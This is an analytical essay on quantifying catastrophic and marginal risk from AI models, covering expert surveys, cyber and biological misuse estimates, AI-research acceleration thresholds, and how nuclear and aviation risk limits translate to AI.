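| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
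| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

On this scale, an incident with 51 deaths is only "substantial", though it would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. A loss of just over $1 billion is "severe". OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers two levels, because thousands of deaths are level 4 and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage are level 5. A probability of "catastrophe" from the Delphi study therefore can't be compared with a developer's assessment under SB 53.

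Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. With pragmatic safeguards, it stayed above 10% in five areas and was at least 5% in all 24. The table lists the five areas with the highest average severity and compares them with the conduct that California's law covers.

| Risk area | Business as usual | Pragmatic safeguards | Covered by California's list of conduct? |
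|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Partly |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Largely |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | Only through its effects |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | No |

Financial losses probably contribute a lot to these percentages. The study's catastrophic level implies $100,000 per death, compared with California's $20 million per death or serious injury, so a catastrophe is much easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by 4% for five years, the extra cost would be $100 billion, even with no deaths. An expert quoted in the study's supplement thought it would be hard to keep losses from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, which also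 comes to $100 billion over five years.

These examples assume that experts should add up losses over the whole period. The scale does not require losses to come from a single incident, and some experts' comments refer to yearly totals, but others may have imagined a single disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that harms at the same level may not be equally bad.

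They also argue that many systems of risk regulation would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. This is surely right for a million deaths, but less obvious for $100 billion in losses spread over five years, roughly 0.02% of the world's output in that time.

Experts may also have used different baselines. One asked whether to count all the harm an AI system causes or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, making them less likely to receive a transplant. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients could not get, replacing the formula might not save them.

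### Why the percentages do not add up

Eighteen areas at 10% each sum to 180%, which is impossible as a probability. If the 18 catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.9^{18}\approx85\%$$

but they are not independent. A cyberattack by a model with dangerous capabilities could belong to two areas at once, and a race between developers could make accidents and misuse more likely together. At the other extreme, every catastrophe could be part of the same few scenarios. The chance of at least one would then be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The study's results are compatible with anything from 21.5% to 100%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they warn readers against inferring that it is high.

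An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts give a probability of 1% and the tenth gives 91%, the mean is 10%, though no expert gave that figure. Saeri and colleagues say their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The headline of MIT's web page for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits this caution and states that 18 areas "carry" at least a 10% probability. The people who chose to take part may have been unusually worried about AI, and earlier research found that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The figures are better evidence that many specialists take these risks seriously than that any particular percentage is right.

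### Delayed and diffuse harms

California's definition doesn't cover power centralisation or false information, which are both in the table of the most severe risks. It also doesn't cover inequality or environmental harm, which, like power centralisation, are among the five areas that stayed above 10% with pragmatic safeguards. These harms are *diffuse*, meaning they result from millions of uses of AI or from changes across an economy, so there may be no single incident to report.

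Diffuse harm can include deaths. Suppose an AI system used in hospitals wrongly rates some patients as healthy, and 100 more of them die each year for ten years. Those 1,000 deaths would be about 20 times California's threshold but would not qualify as a catastrophe.

The definition in the state laws has no time limit, so if a model helped someone build a radiological weapon that killed ten people quickly and 500 later through cancer, all 510 deaths would seem to count. In the Delphi study, experts assessed harm only up to 2030, so cancers that appeared after that would not count. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", which leaves out slow harms that people could still reverse.

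A narrow legal definition is practical. New York's act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, which would be impossible for a gradual rise in inequality, and other laws can deal with discrimination or pollution. The act also requires reports of some smaller events, such as a loss of control that injures one person. A narrow definition becomes misleading when someone takes a low "catastrophic risk" to mean that the technology will do little harm overall.

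A similar misunderstanding arose with the 1975 reactor graphs, which left out latent deaths. This parallel is an inference, not a finding from AI research. Both measures give more weight to harm that people can trace to one event, so they can make a technology look safer than it is if most of its harm takes another form.

Analysts could use radiation doses to estimate the later deaths missing from the reactor figures, at about 700 for every early death. There is no similar model for later deaths from AI, because nobody has defined a unit of exposure to AI and there is no group like the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in whom to measure the risk per unit. The diffuse deaths from AI could be 700 times the deaths from AI catastrophes or a small fraction of them. AI may also prevent deaths, for instance by improving medical diagnosis.

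## How AI reports estimate added risk

People commit fraud, break into computer networks and can start epidemics without any help from AI. A report on an AI model therefore has to estimate its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. Anterola and colleagues, whose July 2026 paper proposes common thresholds for AI companies, calculate it for each type of misuse as

$$\Delta=N_{AI}\,P_{AI}\,h_{AI}-N_0\,P_0\,h_0$$

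where $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the average harm per success. The first three values describe the world with AI and the last three the world without it. Adding the results for every type of misuse gives the total marginal risk.

Suppose that, without AI, criminals attempt a certain attack on companies 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $5 million of damage with each success. With an AI model's help, they make 1,500 attempts a year and succeed 3% of the time, and each success does the same damage.

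$$1{,}000\times0.02\times\$5\text{ million}=\$100\text{ million a year}$$

$$1{,}500\times0.03\times\$5\text{ million}=\$225\text{ million a year}$$

The developer could describe this change in several ways, all of them accurate.

| Form | Figure | How it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Total with AI | $225 million a year | Large, and a careless reader may blame AI for all of it |
| Addition | $125 million a year | The damage that AI causes |
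| Ratio | 2.25 times | Alarming, but without any indication of scale |
| Change in success rate | 1 percentage point | Trivial |

The amount of risk a model adds is the most useful of these measures for deciding whether to release it. A ratio can make that amount seem larger or smaller than it is. For example, increasing a $1 million annual cost to ten times its size adds $9 million a year, while increasing a $500 billion annual cost by 1% adds $5 billion a year.

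The increase can also be split by cause. More attempts alone would add $50 million, and so would the higher success rate alone. The remaining $25 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often. A bank needs this breakdown to choose its defences, since blocking many crude attempts requires different measures from stopping a few better ones.

### Added to what?

The added risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose that criminals would do $200 million of damage a year using the same company's previous model, and $220 million using a competitor's current model.

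| Baseline | Damage at the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100 million | $125 million |
| The company's previous model | $200 million | $25 million |
| A competitor's model | $220 million | $5 million |

AI companies and researchers use several baselines to estimate how much risk a model adds. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares it with the tools available in 2021. In a 2024 experiment at RAND, some teams planned a biological attack with a language model and others with only the internet, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI's fixed date has an advantage over an internet-only group because search engines now use AI to answer many questions, so an internet-only group in 2026 is no longer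 a baseline without AI.

Reports also commonly compare models with human experts. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology problems, while experts score about 22%. Outscoring experts is evidence that a model knows a lot, but it does not measure added harm. The same model might greatly help a novice who could never have consulted a virologist but give little help to a trained virologist.

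Comparing each model only with the one before it lets risk accumulate unnoticed. If every release adds 20% to yearly damage, no single release looks dramatic, but after ten releases the original $100 million has become

$$\$100\text{ million}\times1.2^{10}\approx\$620\text{ million}$$

Small increases in risk can compound across competing companies. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each model raises the possible damage by 10% over the rival's latest, the possible damage will be almost seven times as great after each company has released ten models. Both companies could still truthfully report that none of their models had added more than 10%.

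Developers have a serious reason to consider their competitors. If a rival's model already gives criminals the same help, a company that withholds its own loses customers without making anyone safer. OpenAI accounts for other developers' behaviour through the concept of marginal risk. Google DeepMind similarly says that safeguards will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

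This reasoning works for one company deciding about one model, provided the rival's model stays available. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded in the form of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The reasoning fails for a regulator with power over both companies. Suppose that either model alone would raise annual damage from $100 million to $225 million, and that the second adds nothing further. Each company's marginal risk is zero given the other's release, yet the two models together cause $125 million of damage a year. A regulator needs the comparison with no AI to see this. Reports would ideally publish both figures, one against a fixed baseline without AI and one against what is already available.

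### Murray and colleagues' method

Few records exist from which to take the numbers of attempts and successes with AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, calls for models that trace each step from an AI capability to actual damage, so that analysts can estimate the chance of exceeding a given amount of harm within a given time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this in six steps:

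1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
3. Estimate these values without AI, from past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose *benchmarks*, standard sets of test tasks, that indicate how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how the values would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
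6. Combine the answers by computer simulation, drawing values from the experts' ranges many times over to get a range for the total.

Like the teams that study reactor accidents, Murray and colleagues multiply the probabilities of successive stages, each conditional on success in the earlier ones. Small errors in these probabilities compound. Four stages at 40% each give a 2.6% chance of overall success, but four at 44% give 3.7%, so an expert who estimates each stage a tenth too high overestimates the total by almost half.

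Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that splitting an attack into stages leaves out routes to success that an expert might allow for in a single overall estimate. Two experts may also imagine different attacks while answering the same question.

They tested their review of the no-AI values by planting three false probabilities among the twelve they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with many past incidents to check against.

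The method also leaves out some connections between its inputs. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably try them, but the model does not include this link. In the invented attack, suppose AI is equally likely to help a lot, giving 2,000 attempts with a 5% success rate, or not at all, giving 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate. Multiplying the average number of attempts (1,500) by the average success rate (3%) gives 45 successes and $225 million in damage. But the two possibilities give 100 and 10 successes, an average of 55, so the expected damage is $275 million. The team draws all the values in each simulation from the same expert, which captures this effect only where it shows up as disagreement between experts.

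### Nine cyber scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. A language model playing five invented experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios.

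In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage above the level without AI. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, better odds of success and greater damage per attack, and no one factor dominated across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The comparison between real and simulated experts supports that advice. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans sometimes expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model did. The simulated experts may therefore have underestimated the risk in the eight scenarios that humans did not assess. But the humans are not a reliable standard either, since one of them gave a value that was a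 third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

The study also estimated damage for a future AI that could reliably solve every task in its two benchmarks. At the time, the best system solved 55% of the tasks in one of them, Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% and rejected Cybench as so easy that it couldn't distinguish the latest models. Current AI is therefore close to the study's future case, at least on Cybench.

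An important advantage of the method is that its predictions can be checked against recorded losses. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from a type of attack and losses barely change, its makers have to explain why, whereas a rating of "significant" risk is consistent with almost any outcome. Such checks are hard in practice because AI models and criminals' use of them are changing at the same time, and a rise in losses could have other causes.

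### The harmonized cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues use a similar structure to estimate how much cybercrime a leading AI model would add worldwide. Their baseline is about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The baseline comes from a separate 2026 analysis that reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses and one of American individuals with data on security spending.

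The baseline is about 30 times the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024. Much of the gap exists because the FBI's total includes only losses that victims reported, while the baseline covers the whole world and includes the cost of responding to and defending against attacks. The FBI's total is a reasonable lower bound on global harm but a poor estimate of it.

The "no AI" baseline may also include some damage done with AI. If criminals were already using language models when the surveys took place, the $500 billion includes some of the resulting damage, and subtracting that figure from a later total would understate how much AI had added.

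To estimate how much AI adds, the paper divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and assumes that AI increases attempts of each kind by between 2% and 20%. For serious intrusions into large companies, it takes the success rate of the extra attempts from a test in which models try to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

| Model | Simulated attacks completed | Added damage a year |
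|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading models | 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | 2 of 10 | $55.9 billion |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | 6 of 10 | $67.9 billion |

Against a world without AI, Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion. Against GPT-5.5, released in the same month, it adds only $12 billion.

Little of the estimate in the first row depends on the test. Almost $50 billion of the increase comes from common crimes such as phishing and business fraud, and the paper assigns that amount to a model whether it usually completes the simulated attack or never does.

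### Assumptions behind the cyber estimate

The $500 billion total and the test results come from outside the paper. The authors say they assumed the division into ten kinds of attack, the number of extra attempts and most of the success rates. They chose the values for the ten kinds to make the total $500 billion, so the match with that total is not evidence that the individual values are right.

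Even the success rate from the test is doubtful. Anterola and colleagues also list success rates for the separate stages of such an intrusion, taken from the ransomware scenario of Murray and colleagues. Multiplying these gives 8.4%, while Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack 60% of the time. Anterola and colleagues point out this sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. Using 8.4% instead of 60% would lower the total to about $52 billion.

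A larger omission has the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. The calculation counts the extra attempts that AI makes possible but assumes that criminals who were already active succeed no more often than before. In the invented example, this would include the $75 million from the 500 extra attempts but leave out the $50 million added because the original 1,000 attempts succeed more often. If existing attackers also succeeded at the rates the paper gives for the extra attempts, in every kind of attack where those rates are higher, the estimated increase would go from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

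The estimate also leaves out AI's benefits for defence. Companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their software and detect intruders, so the net addition may be much smaller. The paper calculates that if AI defences prevented three-quarters of the added common crime, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Preventing all of it would leave about $18 billion. Defences would also stop some attacks that criminals would have made without AI. If they prevented 14% of the original $500 billion, they would offset the whole $67.9 billion, making AI's net marginal risk about zero.

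Access to the model matters even more than these assumptions. For a model at the level of Mythos Preview, the paper gives these results:

| Who can use the model | Added damage a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.32 billion |
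| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

The drop from the third row to the fourth depends on how well a company can screen its customers, and the paper has no measurements of this. If four times as much misuse got through as the authors assume, the figure for approved customers would rise to about $1.3 billion.

### Annual totals and single incidents

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the amount of property damage in California's legal definition of a catastrophe. The total for public access to Mythos Preview is far above that threshold. If the FBI's $16.6 billion were the baseline, the addition would shrink in proportion to about $2.3 billion, which is still above it. But the law requires the $1 billion in damage to come from a single incident, while the paper's totals combine millions of crimes over a year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this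 mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

Only two of the paper's ten kinds of attack, those that disrupt critical infrastructure and those on the scale of a whole country, have an average damage above $1 billion. Multiplying the extra attempts for these two by their assumed success rates gives about 0.0026 successes a year, or one roughly every 380 years. The same inputs can therefore support both the claim that AI adds $67.9 billion of damage a year and the claim that it adds a successful attack of either kind once in several centuries.

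The second claim is also incomplete, because average damage does not determine how often damage exceeds the legal threshold. In the paper, attacks through a shared software supplier do $500 million of damage on average, and AI adds about one successful attack every three years. If one in ten of those added attacks did more than $1 billion of damage, AI would add an incident of that size about every 30 years from this kind of attack alone. Estimating the frequency requires the distribution of damage for each kind of attack, from which an analyst could draw a frequency–damage curve like the ones engineers draw for deaths.

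### Why there is no biological threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological weapons, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, and concluded that they had too little evidence to set a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times for analysts to calculate a useful frequency of attempts. Nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

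Tests of AI models do not fill the gap. The paper found no test that met all three of its conditions: the best models had not already mastered it, other groups had validated it, and it covered an attack from beginning to end. Anthropic's trials, in which people plan with and without AI, come closest to covering the whole process. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. The trials were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

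Risk also does not rise in proportion to a model's score. Suppose that success requires both knowledge, which an attacker has half the time, and laboratory skill, which an attacker has one time in 1,000. The chance of having both is 1 in 2,000. A model that supplied all the knowledge would double this to 1 in 1,000, and further gains in its knowledge could not raise the risk. A model that instead raised the chance of adequate laboratory skill to 1 in 10 would multiply the risk by 100. The paper therefore proposes that a future threshold depend on gains at the hardest stages, and warns that automated laboratories could start to make those stages easier.

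### A survey of epidemic risk

When there are no attack records, some researchers ask experts for the probability of the final outcome. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti that supposes AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, then estimates how much this would increase the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. This converts a possible experimental result into a change in risk before anyone has run the experiment.

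The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, put similar questions to a larger group in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The participants then estimated that chance again, assuming AI had reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical problems.

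| Condition | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 0.3% |
| With the stated AI capabilities | 1.5% |
| With those capabilities and strong safeguards | 0.4% |

By these estimates, AI without the safeguards would raise the annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%, a fivefold increase that adds 1.2 percentage points. The safeguards included compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and restrictions on AI models. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from 3% to 14%. Expected deaths would rise by at least 1,200 a year.

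These numbers estimate added risk more directly than a capability test does. But, as with the example plant, years without such an epidemic would do little to show whether they are right. Twenty years without one would be 94% likely if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 74% likely if it were 1.5%.

The difference between the first two rows may not be entirely due to AI. An expert who imagines a world with more capable AI may also imagine cheaper laboratory equipment, which would raise the risk, or faster vaccine development, which would lower it. To isolate AI's effect, the survey would also need experts' estimates of the risk in the same world if attackers could not use the AI models.

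The third row has a similar problem. Screening DNA orders also hinders attackers who don't use AI, so it would lower the 0.3%. The difference between 0.4% and 0.3% therefore understates the risk AI would still add with screening in place.

Most of the experts did not expect these capabilities before 2030, but later tests suggested that an OpenAI model had matched the virologists by April 2025. The 0.3% may therefore have been out of date when the institute published it, at least for experts who had assumed weaker AI. The experts' mistake about timing doesn't show that their 1.5% is wrong, because predicting AI progress and judging what attackers could do with it require different knowledge.

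### Measuring AI research against a trend

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead of estimating harm, and propose a threshold of five times the past trend for at least three months. Faster research doesn't harm anyone directly, but it could make many other risks grow more quickly than defences against them, and there is no precedent from which to estimate the damage.

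They tried this on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, which is a gain of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, based on two older Claude models, was about 16 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

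The proposed threshold combines the companies' own definitions. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is two years' worth of progress in one year. If "several months" means three, both amount to an extra year of progress, since three months at that speed produce fifteen months' worth. But a developer could meet Anthropic's definition without ever reaching five times the trend. If the rate of 2.7 continued for a full year and came mainly from automated research, it would meet Anthropic's definition but not the paper's.

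The trend has to come from a fixed period, for the same reason that a model's risk shouldn't be compared only with its predecessor's. Suppose the speed of progress doubles each year, from 10 points a year to 20, 40 and then 80. By the fourth year, progress is eight times as fast as in the first, but it never crosses a threshold of five times if each year is compared only with the year before.

A break in the trend does not prove that AI caused it, because a company might have bought far more computing power. The paper argues that faster progress deserves attention whatever its cause, which is reasonable if the concern is that defences will fall behind. The measure also lags, because the progress that produced a new model took place before that model could help with research. By the time the model's score crosses the threshold, its developer may already be using it to build the next one.

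## Applying limits on individual and societal risk to AI

To decide whether the risk that an AI model adds is acceptable, a regulator needs a standard for acceptable risk as well as an estimate of the added risk. Nuclear and aviation regulators compare risk estimates with numerical limits, and some researchers think AI should have similar limits.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call these limits risk thresholds. Their example, which leaves the numbers blank, is that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals using it to cause X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. They consider such a limit more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to choose risk thresholds first, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability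 thresholds when making decisions.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most one successful attack on a power grid per century, and expects 50 groups to attempt one each year. The attackers' success rate must not exceed 1 in 5,000, because 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one per century. The company would set its capability threshold at the level of skill where it expects attackers to exceed that rate. If 500 groups would try each year, the threshold is too lenient, but outsiders can at least see which assumption to dispute.

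*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a process closer to reactor licensing. Developers would model the paths from an AI system to actual harm, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying the system. Policymakers would choose the limits.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues think assessors cannot estimate precise probabilities. They want assessors to place each risk in a broad band, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and then compare the results with acceptance criteria. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online survey of safety standards, gives no numerical limit for AI but argues that people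 should tolerate much less risk of extinction than of a skyscraper collapsing.

| Proposal | Unit | What a limit would govern |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Change in the probability of a stated harm | One AI system, in their example |
| Touzet and colleagues | Likelihood and amount of harm | One system, before release |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Bands of likelihood and severity | One system |
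| Stelling and colleagues | Probability and severity in each domain | One company |
| *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* | Log odds, over various periods | The whole industry, by implication |

Limits for individual AI systems, like those for individual reactors, can add up to a large total. If 50 systems may each create a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe a year, the industry's total could reach 1 in 20,000 a year, so somebody would have to divide up an industry-wide limit. AI also has a problem that reactors mostly don't, because a criminal could plan an attack with one company's model and write the software with another's, and it isn't obvious which company's share of the limit the attack should count against.

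AI companies probably shouldn't set the limit themselves. A developer gets the revenue from a model but bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has a reason to choose a lenient limit. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, which compares AI with the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in those industries. In AI, capability thresholds still mostly determine which risks are acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which describes numerical risk tiers as a recent proposal.

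### What the older limits cover

A limit borrowed from another field has to keep its original unit. Koessler and colleagues give the British nuclear limits "per plant-year", but the Office for Nuclear Regulation defines its best-known limit differently. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) gives figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year for one person's risk of death from all accidents at a site.

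Accident frequency is naturally measured per plant-year, but the British figures measure the risk to a person. If a plant's only possible serious accident had a 1 in 20 chance of killing the most exposed neighbour, the plant could have that accident once in 500 years and still meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Someone who mistook the limit for an accident frequency would think it allowed the accident only once in 10,000 years.

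Replacing "site" with "plant" causes an error in the other direction. ONR sets separate targets for each facility, and calculates that a facility just meeting them would expose a neighbour to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million a year, a tenth of the site figures. Giving each plant the whole site's allowance would multiply a neighbour's risk, as with the Korean reactors that share a site. For AI, the closest equivalent of a site is probably a company, and the closest equivalent of a plant is probably a model. A company with 20 models would get 20 allowances under the "per plant" reading, but only one under the regulator's rule.

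Britain also has a nuclear limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people, but ONR counts only deaths in the UK population over a 100-year period. An accident that killed 60 people in Britain and 5,000 in France would therefore not count as one of these accidents. A national regulator may have practical reasons to count only domestic deaths, but doing so would be strange for an AI model with users in every country.

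The 2014 document calls the lower figure in each pair an objective. A consultation draft of the next edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), renames these figures "regulatory focus levels" and tells inspectors not to treat them as targets. The draft also says that the risk framework has no legal status.

An operator also cannot meet the British limits just by averaging a brief danger over many safe years. Suppose an AI company runs an experiment for one week with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone, and takes no other risks for 50 years. Its average risk over that period is 1 in a million a year. But if the experiment continued all year, the chance would be about 1 in 400, which is about 26 times Britain's upper limit for one person. ONR wants operators to avoid such short-term risks except in special circumstances, and says a short duration alone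 does not justify them. This rule seems well worth copying for AI, because much of the danger could come in the weeks after a new model first runs.

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* has a broader problem with units. It converts limits from many industries to log odds,

$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so that a chance of 1 in a million becomes about −6. The conversion makes very small numbers easier to read but leaves their time periods different. The survey lists −7 for failures of a car's brake lights and −5 for core damage in a reactor in several countries. The brake-light limit looks a hundred times stricter, but it is per hour, and the reactor limit is per year. Over a year of continuous use, the brake lights could fail with a probability of about 1 in 1,100, which is 88 times the reactor limit.

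Some entries aren't probabilities of harm. The survey gives −4 for the risk to the public from a US space launch, but the rule limits the *expected number* of casualties to 0.0001, and an expected number can exceed one. Another entry is physicists' five-sigma standard for claiming a discovery, which is meant to prevent false claims, not accidents. These mistakes don't undermine the survey's main criticism, that people discuss chances of extinction far above the limits for a risk to one person. A 10% chance of extinction this century is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times Britain's upper limit for a member of the public.

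Aviation's best-known risk limit would be especially misleading for AI. The US limit for failures that prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website with the same title as Koessler and colleagues' paper, cites this limit but warns readers to "beware the analogy". A million copies of an AI model running all year would total 8.8 billion hours, so applying the same limit to each hour that a copy runs would allow about nine catastrophes a year.

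### When everyone would die

If an accident would kill everyone, each person's risk equals the probability of the accident. A limit of 1 in a million a year on individual risk therefore allows a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=8{,}000\ \text{deaths a year}$$

A limit on societal risk gives a very different answer. Take the British criterion for industrial sites, at most one accident with 50 or more deaths in 5,000 years, and extend it with a slope of 1:

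$$F(8\text{ billion})\le\frac{1}{5{,}000}\times\frac{50}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}=1.25\times10^{-12}\ \text{a year}$$

This is about 1.25 in a trillion, or once in 800 billion years. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year.

| Limit applied to human extinction | Yearly chance it allows | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for one person | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British upper nuclear limit for 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
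| British lower figure for one person | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| US early-death objective | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| British industrial criterion, slope 1 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| British industrial criterion, slope 2 | About 1 in 10²⁰ | Less than 1 in 10 billion |

The first row would allow almost a 1% chance of extinction every century. The third row is also too lenient, because it allows 8,000 expected deaths a year, more than four times the toll of American air travel in the NRC's 1975 table.

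The two British approaches give the same limit for the kind of plant their designers had in mind. If an accident would kill all 10,000 of a plant's neighbours, the lower individual figure and the slope-1 line both allow it once in a million years, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. As the exposed population grows, the individual figure allows the same frequency, so expected deaths rise in proportion. The slope-1 line lowers the allowed frequency, which keeps expected deaths from any single size of accident at 0.01 a year. With 8 billion people exposed, the individual figure allows 800,000 times as many expected deaths as the line.

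Regulators limit individual risk mainly to protect the few people who live near a hazard from bearing an unfair share of it. Everyone would share the risk of extinction equally, but that would not protect anyone. Smaller disasters can also pose a low risk to each person while causing many deaths in total. If AI had a 2% chance each year of killing a million people at random, the average person's risk would be 2.5 in a million a year, one-fortieth of Britain's upper limit, yet the expected number of deaths would be 20,000 a year.

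The societal criterion fits AI no better. HSE meant it for industrial sites and doubts that it suits even a burst dam. It describes an accident with 50 deaths, so applying it to 8 billion deaths means extrapolating by a factor of 160 million. The choice of slope then matters more than the original judgement, since a slope of 2 makes the limit 160 million times stricter than a slope of 1 does. Regulators disagree even about much smaller disasters. Koessler and colleagues report that acceptable levels for an accident with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

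Nobody could show that an AI system met a limit of 1.25 in a trillion. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly risk below the limit, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake and the true risk is 1 in a million. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in a billion, 800 times the limit. A regulator who enforced the limit would in effect ban the technology. A ban may be defensible, but it should have its own justification.

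The American rule of 0.1% of background risk gives an intermediate limit if the background is the risk of extinction instead of accidental death. Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, which suggests that natural hazards have less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping us out each year. A thousandth of that is 1 in 100 million, or 80 expected deaths a year. But our survival is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks, because if humans had died out, nobody would be here to estimate the risk.

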